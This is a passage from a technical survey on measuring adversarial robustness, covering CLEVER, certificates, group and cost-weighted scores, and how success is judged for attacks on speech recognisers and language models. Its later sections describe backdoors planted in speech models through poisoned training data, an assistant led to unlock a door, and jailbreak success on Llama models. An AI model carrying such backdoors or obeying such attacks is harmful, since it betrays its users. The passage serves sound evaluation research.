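The fit in step 5 matters because the largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the true maximum. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the distributions that the batch maxima can follow, and the end-point of the fitted distribution lies above the observed values.

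The untargeted version repeats all of this for every wrong class and takes the smallest score, so CLEVER passes the easiest-target test by construction. This requires a lot of computation when there are many classes. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points but found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough. One batch took 5 seconds for ResNet-50 on a single graphics card, so 50 batches would take about four minutes for one target and about 69 hours per image for all 999 ImageNet targets. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

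They compared CLEVER with the distances that Carlini and Wagner's attack found on the same images. In each cell below, the first number is the mean L2 distance of the attack and the second is the mean CLEVER score:

| Network | Least likely target | Random target | Runner-up target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.767 / 0.357 | 0.647 / 0.299 | 0.212 / 0.134 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.628 / 0.524 | 0.595 / 0.466 | 0.287 / 0.234 |
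| One-hidden-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1.123 / 0.620 | 0.673 / 0.597 | 0.262 / 0.599 |
| Network with bounded activations, MNIST | 2.349 / 3.312 | 1.923 / 2.565 | 1.404 / 1.583 |

On the ImageNet networks, CLEVER is lower than the attack's distance, as a lower bound should be, and it ranks the three kinds of target in the same order. The attack moved the CIFAR-10 images to the runner-up class at a mean distance of 0.262, so CLEVER's mean of 0.599 can't be a valid lower bound. On the MNIST network, CLEVER is too high for all three kinds of target.

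An average can also hide errors on individual images. On Inception-v3, the CLEVER score exceeded the attack's L2 distance for 25% of images with the least likely target, 23% with a random target and 15% with the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it did so for at most 4% of images.

Weng and colleagues suggest a large gap between the CLEVER score and an attack's distance may mean a better attack exists. It may also mean the score is too low, and one can't tell which from the numbers alone.

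### The criticism of CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. As a counterexample, he takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and adds a step that rounds each input value to one of a fixed number of levels. The output doesn't change between levels, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. The sampled gradients make the output look constant, so CLEVER gives the network a very high score even though it is as vulnerable as before.

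CLEVER assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, and rounding violates this assumption because it creates jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with very steep ramps. The function then satisfies the assumption, but the random points that CLEVER samples almost never land on a ramp. He adds that rounding inside a computer can also set small gradients to zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

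Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answer that the score is for people who know how the network works. Such a person can treat the rounding step as if it left the input unchanged when computing gradients. They tried this on an ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, with 100 images:

| L2 distance or score | Runner-up | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |
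| CLEVER, no defence | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| CLEVER, fewer colour levels | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| CLEVER, JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The attack's distances were measured on the undefended network. Reducing the colour levels and compressing the image both hide gradients, but neither raised the score once the evaluator corrected for this.

This answers the objection for a rounding step that the evaluator knows about, but it doesn't help when the gradients vanish for an unknown reason. It also doesn't answer the main objection, because the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results above show that the estimate can exceed the true distance even without a rounding step. CLEVER therefore fails the bounds test, although its formula would pass with the exact Lipschitz constant.

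*On Extensions of CLEVER* also proposes a version that accounts for how quickly the gradient changes. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it gave a higher score than the original for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% with a random target and 46% with the least likely one. This version also estimates a maximum from samples, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate.

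### Why pairwise bounds can be loose

CLEVER's targeted version compares the target only with the predicted class. A target has to beat every class, so even an exact calculation can underestimate the distance. Take three classes whose scores depend on a single input value x:

- A = 1
- B = x
- C = 2x − 1.5

Suppose a model gives A, B and C scores of 1, x and 2x − 1.5, and outputs the one with the highest score. At x = 0, the scores are 1, 0 and −1.5, so the model outputs A. An attacker wants the model to output C and can only increase x. C overtakes A at x = 1.25, but B's score there is also 1.25, which is higher than both, so the model outputs B. The model outputs C only once C overtakes B, at x = 1.5.

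The pairwise method gives 1.25, since A leads C by 2.5 and the lead shrinks by 2 per unit. This is a valid lower bound on the true distance of 1.5, but the gap between them can be much larger. If B were 2x − 1, it would always be 0.5 above C, so the attacker could never get C, but the pairwise bound would still be 1.25.

Weng and colleagues call an attack targeted when the model outputs the target class, but they define targeted robustness as the distance within which the target doesn't score higher than the originally predicted class. With more than two classes, the target can score higher than the original class without being the model's output, because a third class may score higher still.

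An evaluator can tighten the bound by comparing the target with every class that starts ahead of it and taking the largest result. For C, the comparison with A gives 1.25. B starts 1.5 ahead of C, and that lead shrinks by 1 per unit, so the comparison with B gives 1.5. The larger value, 1.5, is the exact distance in this case. On a large network, this method requires many more estimates for each target.

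The untargeted bound, however, is exact here. The smallest pairwise distance is the distance to B, which is the first wrong class to overtake A, at x = 1, and no other class is ahead of B there.

### What a certificate guarantees for each target

An untargeted certificate for a correctly classified image rules out every target up to the same distance. For image 1, that distance can't exceed 2 steps, because dog is 2 steps away. The certificate therefore doesn't establish whether the attacker can get ship at 3 steps or truck at 8.

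A targeted certificate proves that no change below a stated size can make the model output one particular class. At a budget of 8, perfect targeted certificates would prove 9 of the 15 image-target pairs safe. Perfect untargeted certificates would cover only image 5, which accounts for 3 pairs. The lack of an untargeted certificate is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can reach a given target.

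Interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each logit, can produce both kinds. Suppose the ranges within the budget are:

| Class | Lowest logit | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|
| cat (true class) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| dog | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| ship | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| truck | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The untargeted certificate fails because dog's score might exceed cat's. But truck can't be the output, since dog's score is always at least 2.0 and truck's is at most 1.5. Comparing truck only with cat would not have proved this. Ship can't be the output either, because cat's score is always higher, so only dog remains undecided.

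Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks. It runs the model on many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and outputs the class predicted most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing (2019)* gives a procedure that returns a class and an L2 radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change, or abstains if it can't show that the top class has a probability above one half. The guarantee holds with a probability the evaluator sets in advance, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

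If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the top class, the radius is:

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. This formula assumes that all the remaining probability could belong to one rival. As *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers (2020)* explains, using the runner-up's own probability gives a larger radius. Putting the target's probability q in its place gives a radius for that target:

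(σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

The same reasoning applies because the smoothed classifier can't output the target until the target is at least as probable as the original top class. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the probabilities under noise are 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog, 0.04 for ship and 0.01 for truck. The simple formula gives a radius of 0.42 for every target, while the targeted formula gives 0.47 for dog, 0.65 for ship and 0.79 for truck. The smallest targeted radius, 0.47, is the untargeted radius, so the conversion passes the easiest-target test.

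*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* observed that most of the probability outside the top class usually goes to a single runner-up. The simple formula therefore underestimates the radius only slightly in an untargeted evaluation, but by much more when the target is one of the other classes. A targeted radius can exist even when the simple procedure abstains. For example, with probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog, 0.14 for ship and 0.01 for truck, the radius for truck is 0.55.

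In practice, the evaluator estimates these probabilities from samples, so the formula needs a lower bound on p and an upper bound on q. If each of three targeted certificates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 0.3%.

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing (2023)* adapts smoothing to cases where some errors cost more than others.

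### What each conversion keeps and loses

| Metric | Targeted form | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 100% minus the targeted success rate | the attack's upper bound; the untargeted score on correctly classified images, with the easiest targets | with random targets, the share of images that are safe; comparability across class counts |
| Accuracy under attack | share still correct under a targeted attack | almost nothing, because it depends on what the attack does when it misses | the rule that a stronger attack can't raise robustness |
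| Untargeted success rate | random-target success rate R | a lower limit on U | the exact value of U, which may be up to K − 1 times as high |
| Smallest perturbation | smallest change that produces the target | both bounds; the untargeted distance, as the minimum over targets | any fixed ratio between the two distances |
| Untargeted margin | targeted margin | the sign, with the largest margin over wrong classes | the size, when two wrong classes outrank the true one |
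| Worst-case loss | lowest loss on the target | an attack bound and a certificate bound, on opposite sides from before | the untargeted loss; comparability across class counts |
| CLEVER | lead over the target divided by its estimated fastest rate of change | the untargeted score, as the minimum over targets | tightness, because other classes may block the target; CLEVER has no guaranteed bound in either form |
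| Certificate | radius within which the model can't output the target | the proof; the untargeted radius, as the minimum over targets | a single radius that covers every target |

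## Scoring attacks on groups of classes and errors of unequal harm

Some attackers need a particular kind of error, which any of several classes could produce. Someone who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly could alter a 60 km/h sign so that a car's classifier outputs "stop", "no entry" or "no vehicles". Any of these would work, but an output of "80 km/h" would not. An untargeted success rate would still count "80 km/h" as a success, while a targeted rate would count only whichever one of the three classes was chosen as the target.

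Lin and colleagues score such attacks by group-based robustness. The evaluator names a set S of source classes and a set T of target classes, and an attack succeeds if the model assigns an input from any class in S to any class in T. The target set can depend on the source class.

In the six-image example, cats and dogs are animals, and ships and trucks are vehicles. With a budget of 8 steps, the attacker can get 2 of the 3 correctly classified animals labelled as vehicles (image 1 as a ship and image 3 as a truck) but neither of the 2 vehicles labelled as an animal. Neither the untargeted rate of 80% nor the random-target rate of 40% shows this difference between the two directions.

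### How untargeted attacks miss group errors

Untargeted attacks tend to make a model predict a class that resembles the true one. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) ran untargeted projected gradient descent on three CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Between 76% and 80% of the resulting errors confused one animal with another or one vehicle with another, compared with 47% if the wrong class were chosen at random. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) likewise found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under attack mostly confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another. On ImageNet, Ozbulak (2021) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* that 71% of the adversarial examples that transferred between models were classified as one of the model's top five classes for the original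 image.

To measure errors between groups, Ma and colleagues attack every class outside the image's own group in turn. They tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups of five. The table gives the share of images that each model kept in the right group:

| Training | Untargeted attack | Attack on every class outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | 37.0% | 24.0% |
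| Adversarial, random targets outside the group | 40.8% | 21.0% |
| TRADES | 41.3% | 28.8% |

The untargeted attack made every model look much safer than it was. Training with random targets also did better than ordinary adversarial training under the untargeted attack but worse under the group attack. That reversal may be due to chance, because the group attack covered only 1,000 images and the difference is 3 points.

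The same caution applies to the paper's proposed defence, which uses one network to choose the group and others to choose the class within it. Under the strongest group attack, it raised the figure from 24.0% to 24.4% for adversarial training and from 28.8% to 28.9% for TRADES, gains of four images and one image respectively.

The group attack may have missed some errors. A run counts as successful only if the final output is the class it aimed at, so a run on a cat image that aims at "truck" but produces "ship" counts as a failure. A group evaluation should count any class in the target set as a success.

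### The formal experiment

Lin and colleagues define group-based robustness through an experiment like those that cryptographers use to define security:

1. A sampler draws one or more inputs.
2. The attacker returns pairs, each consisting of a drawn input x and a modified version x'.
3. For each pair, the experiment records the true class of x and the model's output for x'.
4. The attacker wins if the recorded set of class pairs is on a list of winning sets and every x' passes a test of closeness to its x.

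Group-based robustness is the probability that the attacker loses. The list of winning sets expresses the goal:

| Goal | Winning sets |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | any single pair (s, t) with t ≠ s |
| Targeted | for each source class s, the single pair (s, t) with one chosen t |
| Group | any single pair with s in S and t in T |
| Several errors together | sets of several pairs, all of which the attacker must achieve |

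The last row covers goals that can't be scored one image at a time. Suppose a bank vault opens only when a face-recognition system has recognised three different employees. A gang of burglars then has to impersonate three different employees, but it doesn't matter which burglar passes for which employee. In the six-image example, an attacker who needs one animal labelled "ship" and another labelled "truck" can succeed with images 1 and 3 but not with images 1 and 2.

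The definition allows x' to equal x, so mistakes the model makes without any attack count in the attacker's favour. The definition also includes misclassified inputs like image 6, the ship that the model already labels as a truck. The attacker can make the model label that image as a dog with a change of 7 steps, so including it raises the vehicle-to-animal rate from 0 of 2 to 1 of 3.

### A thousand traffic-sign models

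Lin and colleagues tested whether the usual metrics already capture group-based robustness, using classifiers they trained on GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The source classes were speed limits and signs that end a restriction. The targets were the three signs that require an immediate stop, plus any speed limit no more than half the true one. For example, a 20 km/h sign had three targets and a 120 km/h sign had seven.

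They adversarially trained five network designs under each of two norms, with budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. For each of the ten combinations, they trained 100 copies that differed only in random starting weights. They then attacked every target in turn with APGD, using the minimal-difference loss, and compared the result with clean accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness.

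According to the paper's text, the correlation between group-based robustness and each of the other three metrics was between −0.4 and 0.4 within each combination. In the plot's caption, this holds only for most combinations. In most combinations, group-based robustness also varied more between copies than the other metrics did.

This evidence is useful for choosing among retrained copies of one network. A correlation of 0.4 means one metric accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other, so the copy with the best untargeted score may well not be the best at resisting false stop signs.

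The metrics may be more closely related in general than this result suggests. The copies were all very similar, and correlations shrink when the range of models is narrow. If the comparison had included undefended networks, which usually fail under every kind of attack, the correlations would probably have been much higher. Measurement noise also lowers correlations. If half the variance of each metric were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. With 100 models, even a weak correlation of 0.4 is too large to put down to chance.

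Part of the difference between the two metrics may come from the source images rather than the targets, because untargeted robustness included all 43 kinds of sign while group-based robustness included only speed-related ones. An evaluator can separate the two effects by computing the untargeted rate on the source classes alone.

### Losses for a set of targets

Attacking every target in turn is slow when the set is large. Lin and colleagues therefore extended the minimal-difference loss, which adds up the leads of all classes ahead of one target, to a whole set. With z_i for the logit of class i and δ for a tiny constant, the two new losses are:

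- MDMAX: sum of max(0, z_i + δ − highest logit in T) over all classes i outside T
- MDMUL: sum, over all targets t in T, of ln( sum of max(0, z_i + δ − z_t) over all classes i outside T )

MDMAX uses only the target that currently has the highest logit, and it reaches zero when that target ranks first. MDMUL uses all the targets. It falls to minus infinity as soon as any target has a higher logit than every class outside the target set, so the attack has to stop at that point and keep the image.

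In the near miss on image 1, the logits are 2.0 for cat, 3.1 for dog, 0.5 for ship and 2.9 for truck, and T contains the two vehicles, ship and truck. Truck trails only dog, by 0.2, so MDMAX is 0.2. Ship trails cat by 1.5 and dog by 2.6, a total of 4.1, so MDMUL is ln 0.2 + ln 4.1, or about −0.2.

This case also shows how the shortcut can fail. With a budget of 8 steps, an attack can reach ship, which is 7 steps away, but not truck, which is 9 steps away. From this point MDMAX would target only truck. MDMUL would still include ship, but the logarithm gives truck's term about 20 times as much weight as ship's. Attacking the two classes separately would succeed with ship.

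The table compares the new losses with an exhaustive attack, which tries every target. Times are in seconds per batch on one graphics card, for the largest target sets. The last column gives the success rate of the new losses divided by that of the exhaustive attack, as a range over all tests on each data set.

| Data set | Targets | Every target | MDMAX | MDMUL | Relative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
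| Traffic signs (ResNet, L∞) | 7 | 17.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.62–1.04 |
| Faces of 60 people | 50 | 845.9 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 0.30–1.21 |
| ImageNet (L∞) | 50 | 280.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.62–1.15 |

The new losses are faster than the exhaustive attack by a factor roughly equal to the number of targets. The gap narrows if the exhaustive attack stops at the first target it reaches, but on the faces it still took 58 seconds per image, compared with 2.6 for MDMAX. Attacking one random target takes about as long as using the new losses but works less often. On ImageNet, the new losses succeeded 7 to 42 times as often.

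A relative success of 0.30 means the fast attack missed at least 70% of the successes the exhaustive attack found. The new losses therefore suit training and quick comparisons, but a published robustness score should come from attacking every target. Values above 1 mean the exhaustive attack also misses some successes, so running both is worthwhile.

For goals like the vault, Lin and colleagues count how many image-target pairs the attacker must try before enough different impersonations succeed. They tried the most promising pairs first, ranking them mainly by the minimal-difference loss before the attack or after one step of it. Compared with trying pairs in random order, the best strategy needed 12% to 49% as many attempts on the faces and 1% to 5% as many on ImageNet under L2.

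### Weighting errors by harm

A group score treats every error inside the target set as equally bad and every other error as harmless. A cost matrix makes finer distinctions. It gives each pair of true class y and output t a cost C(y, t), and the evaluator can then compute a cost-weighted score:

mean over images of [ highest C(y, t) among the targets t that the attacker can reach within ε ]

The highest cost is the right choice for an attacker who gets one output per image and picks the most damaging one. Suppose that labelling an animal as a vehicle costs 10, labelling a vehicle as an animal costs 5, and confusing two classes of the same kind costs 1. At a budget of 8, the five images give:

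| Image | Reachable targets | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cat) | dog, ship | 10 |
| 2 (cat) | dog | 1 |
| 3 (dog) | cat, truck | 10 |
| 4 (ship) | truck | 1 |
| 5 (truck) | none | 0 |

The score is 22/5, or 4.4. If the attacker could reach every target, it would be (3 × 10 + 2 × 5)/5, or 8.

The cost-weighted score can change while the untargeted rate stays the same. The untargeted rate is 80% at every budget from 5 to 9 steps, but the cost-weighted score rises from 0.8 at 5 steps to 4.4 at 7, because the two extra steps let the attacker get two of the animals labelled as vehicles.

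The costs are a judgment, so the evaluator should test how much the result depends on them:

| Animal to vehicle | Vehicle to animal | Within a kind | Score | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4.4 | 8 | 55% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 8 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 7 | 34% |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 4.4 | 46 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |

With equal costs, the score is the untargeted success rate. Ignoring confusions within a kind makes little difference here, but swapping the two larger costs nearly halves the score. In the fourth row, the score stays at 4.4 because the attacker can't get any vehicle labelled as an animal. The maximum rises, however, so the score's share of it falls to 10% even though the attacker can do as much damage as before. The raw score is therefore safer to publish than the share.

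The choice of costs can also change which of two models scores better. Suppose that on a second classifier the attacker can get one animal labelled as a vehicle, one vehicle labelled as an animal, and the other three images confused only within their kind. The score is (10 + 5 + 3)/5 = 3.6, which is better than the first classifier's 4.4 because lower is better. If the vehicle-to-animal cost rises from 5 to 10, the second classifier's score becomes 4.6, which is worse than the first's. The two scores are equal at a cost of 9. An evaluator who can't justify a cost below 9 over one above it shouldn't rank these two models, and should publish the counts for each kind of error so that readers can apply their own costs.

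*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) adds up the costs of all the targets that can't be ruled out for an image, instead of taking the highest. With exact distances, this gives 11, 1, 11, 1 and 0 for the five images, a mean of 4.8 out of a possible 17. The sum measures how many harmful options the attacker has. With many classes, though, minor errors can outweigh serious ones. An image with 20 reachable targets that cost 1 each would count twice as much as an image with one that costs 10.

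### Training against the costly errors

Zhang and Evans also train networks to resist the costly errors in particular. They start from a method that computes a guaranteed lower limit J on how far the true class stays ahead of a given target, whatever the attacker does within the budget. Their training loss is the usual cross-entropy on unmodified images plus a penalty for each image:

α × ln( 1 + sum of C(y, t) × e^(−J) over all costly targets t )

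The penalty is large when a target has a high cost and the guaranteed lead is small or negative. A target with a cost of 0 adds nothing to the penalty, even if the network is vulnerable to attacks aimed at that target. The constant α sets the weight of robustness relative to accuracy on unmodified images.

On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 2/255, they compared this with training against all errors equally. The middle columns give the share of source images without a certificate against the costly targets:

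| Costly errors | Trained against all errors | Trained against the costly ones | Change in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any animal to any vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% to 26.7% |
| Any vehicle to any animal | 12.1% | 8.0% | 31.8% to 27.6% |
| Cat to airplane | 9.3% | 2.6% | 31.8% to 28.6% |
| Frog to bird | 19.9% | 1.2% | 31.8% to 27.9% |

Clean error fell as well, probably because the network no longer had to resist harmless changes.

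Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs. For a forger who alters the digits on a cheque to raise the amount, they set the cost to the square of the difference between the digits, so turning a 1 into a 9 has a cost of 64 and turning it into a 2 has a cost of 1. On MNIST, training with these costs reduced the mean summed cost from 2.25 to 0.95. They acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no natural costs and that their method works only for small networks.

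Lin and colleagues trained a face-recognition network against impersonation in a small version of the vault problem, with five burglars and five employees. Their training penalises the network for mistaking a burglar for an employee, but not for mistaking one burglar for another. Across four random selections of people, the burglars failed to achieve three different impersonations in 65% to 97% of trials, compared with 31% to 68% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy on unmodified faces stayed at 98% or 99%.

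A network can get a perfect group score by never outputting any target class. For example, a network that never outputs "stop" can't mistake another sign for a stop sign, and its average accuracy may barely drop if stop signs are rare. Lin and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy on the target classes, and anyone who publishes a group score should do the same.

### Certificates for groups of errors

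*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* extends certificates to larger networks and to sets of costly targets. Its group radius uses the probability of the most likely costly target, so it equals the smallest radius for any single target in the group. In the earlier smoothing example, the radii were 0.65 for ship and 0.79 for truck, so no change smaller than 0.65 can make the smoothed classifier output a vehicle. The untargeted certificate covers changes only up to 0.47.

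The paper also presents a way to train networks to enlarge these radii. In one CIFAR-10 test where only one source-target pair counted as harmful, with an L2 budget of 0.5, this method certified 92.4% of the source images, compared with 58.0% for the best method that treats all errors alike. At a budget of 0.25, it certified a similar share to Zhang and Evans's method (93.5% compared with 92.4%), but its overall accuracy was much higher (80.9% compared with 61.2%).

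The results were less encouraging on HAM10k, a set of photographs of skin lesions. The paper set the cost of calling a malignant lesion benign at ten times that of the reverse error. With only two classes, each image has one possible error, but the costs still matter because they differ between images. Certified robustness on the cost-sensitive images rose from 21.1% with the best ordinary method to 34.4%. But even without an attack, the network recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions, and a lesion it misses can't be certified as robust.

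Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, take the opposite approach and specify which confusions don't matter. Their network rejects an input unless it can prove that, for some k, the same k classes stay ranked highest under every perturbation within the budget and all belong to one permitted set. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, many pictures of highways also show rivers or fields. Allowing any class to share a set with "highway" and "river" raised the percentage of images with a correct certified answer from 74.9% to 79.8%. Also allowing confusion between two kinds of cropland raised it to 81.9%. On CIFAR-100, allowing confusion within each group of five classes raised it from 28.1% to 32.3%. Part of each gain comes from the easier definition of success.

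This condition is stricter than a group goal requires. With the earlier logit ranges of 1.0 to 3.0 for cat, 2.0 to 4.0 for dog, −1.0 to 0.0 for ship and 0.0 to 1.5 for truck, dog always scores above both vehicles, so the output is certain to be an animal. But if cat and dog are the classes that may be confused, the network would still reject the image, because truck's highest logit is above cat's lowest and the ranges therefore don't guarantee that cat and dog remain the top two. An evaluator who only needs to rule out vehicles should instead check whether some animal's lowest logit is above the highest logit of every vehicle.

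## Scoring targeted attacks on systems that output text, speech or actions

An image classifier outputs one class from a fixed list, so an evaluator can check for the target by comparing two labels. A speech recogniser or language model can express the same target in many ways. If a target sentence contains five words that each have one acceptable synonym, it has 2⁵ = 32 acceptable versions. The target is a set of outputs, like the groups of classes in the previous section, but nobody can list all its members. Evaluators therefore use a rule that approximates the set, and its errors change the success rate.

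### Six match rules

Suppose an attacker wants a smart-home assistant to unlock the front door. The evaluator can compare the output with the target sentence "unlock the front door" or look at the lock. Each rule can fail in both directions:

| Rule | What counts as a success | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the output is the target sentence | the speaker really said "unlock the front door" | "please unlock the front door" |
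| Substring match | the output contains the target sentence | "I won't unlock the front door" | "the front door is now unlocked" |
| Word error rate | at most 25% errors against the target | "lock the front door" | "could you please unlock the front door" |
| Similarity score | the output is numerically close to the target in meaning | "never unlock the front door" | "let the visitor in" |
| Model judge | a language model decides that the output fulfils the target | a refusal that describes the lock in detail | a confirmation in a language the judge reads badly |
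| Action check | the lock is open after the run | the user had also asked for the door to be unlocked | the assistant obeyed but named the wrong door |

An action check is usually the best choice when the system can act, because it measures whether the attacker got what they wanted. For a system that only produces text, the best choice depends on how much of the wording matters to the attacker.

### Speech recognition

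The standard score for transcripts is the word error rate, which *SoundBreak* defines as:

(substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words in the reference

An untargeted attack succeeds when the transcript has a high word error rate against what the speaker said, whereas a targeted attack succeeds when the rate is low with the target sentence as the reference. Suppose the speaker says "play some quiet music" and the target is again "unlock the front door". The transcript "hey sun quiet music" has an error rate of 50% against the speech and 100% against the target, so the attack corrupted the transcript without bringing it any closer to the target. The transcript "unlock the front floor" has an error rate of 100% against the speech and 25% against the target.

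*GhostPrefix* (2026) scores three attack goals differently. For untargeted attacks, it reports the average word error rate against the true transcript. For targeted attacks, it requires an exact match, because the attacker dictates the whole transcript. The third goal is to insert a phrase at the start and leave the rest unchanged. An attempt succeeds if the transcript begins with the phrase, even if the rest is garbled. The paper measures damage to the rest separately, as the word error rate against the clean transcript. On one recogniser, the phrase appeared in 94.15% of attempts and the remainder had an error rate of about 4%.

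Exact match is a strict measure for long targets. If a recogniser produces each word of a 20-word target with a probability of 95%, independently, it gets the whole target right only 36% of the time. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) counts only perfect transcripts as successes but also reports word and phoneme error rates. It averages the results over ten loudspeaker playbacks of each recording, since the room and the microphone change the sound a little each time.

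Some attackers want to change only certain words. *GhostWord* (2026) studies backdoors, which attackers plant by tampering with the training data, and measures the share of target words that appear in their intended positions. It first checks whether the target word is already in the original transcript, which prevents the false positive in the first row of the table. A strict position rule can still cause false negatives, because one extra word at the start shifts every later word out of position.

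*You Are the Trigger* (2026) likewise scores only the words the attacker meant to change. Under this rule, a model without a backdoor scored 3.4% on the target speaker's recordings, so a success rate of a few percent would not show that the attack worked. The rule also does not measure damage elsewhere. On LibriSpeech, a standard set of recorded speech, the backdoor raised the ordinary word error rate from 3.5% to 6.3%.

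In speech translation, the exact words matter less than the meaning. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports two scores for similarity to the target meaning, ESIM and NSCORE, along with the number of successes in ten attempts. For attacks on English speech, the results for three output languages were:

| Output language | ESIM | NSCORE | Successes |
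|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.98 | 0.81 | 10 of 10 |
| Spanish | 0.94 | 0.88 | 9 of 10 |
| Italian | 0.81 | 0.59 | 9 of 10 |

The two similarity scores rank the attack's performance in Mandarin and Spanish in opposite order. Spanish and Italian have the same number of successes despite very different similarity scores, so a threshold chosen for one language may be wrong for another.

### Language models and classifiers as judges

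A model judge can recognise a paraphrase that a word-matching rule would miss, but its criterion is often unclear. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that test whether language models will produce harmful answers. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

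Wan and colleagues then ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3, and compared them with labels by one of the authors. The success rate on a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human labelled as successes. The counts for four of the evaluators give these overall rates:

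| Evaluator | Human-labelled successes found | Other answers counted as successes | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 of 48 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 of 48 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 | 45 | 5.6% |

The human labels give a success rate of 4.6%. OpenAI Moderation's rate is within about one percentage point of that, but of the 58 answers it classifies as successes, the human labeled only 13 as successes. The rates are close because its missed successes and false alarms nearly cancel out, so a plausible overall rate doesn't show that a judge classifies individual answers accurately.

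OpenAI Moderation scores the answer without taking the request as input, so it is unsuitable for evaluating targeted attacks. When an attacker asked Llama-3 for fake news, it produced an absurd story about pirates, which both OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 3 flagged for violence. The attacker hadn't asked for violence, so this was at most an untargeted success. A judge for targeted attacks has to take the target as input and score whether the output fulfils it.

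The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge rated answers from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top rating gave 1.3%. The judge closest to the human labels gave a yes-or-no answer and had explicit criteria in its instructions. However, all the human labels came from one person, and another annotator might have used a different threshold.

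### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct the success rate. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of real failures that it recognises. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result, which in these terms is:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

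Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity measures a success rate of 30%. The true rate is (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 20%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge correctly counts 180 of the 200 real successes and wrongly counts 120 of the 800 failures as successes, for a total of 300.

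The correction can be no more accurate than the estimates it uses. If the evaluator measured the specificity on 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 91%, and the corrected success rate could be from 10% to 26%. When real successes are rare, false alarms far outnumber them. With a true success rate of 1%, the measured rate with the same judge would be about 16%.

A judge can also distort a comparison between two systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 76% and 84% on the first system but 90% and 70% on the second. The evaluator therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, and for each attack if the attacks produce different kinds of output.

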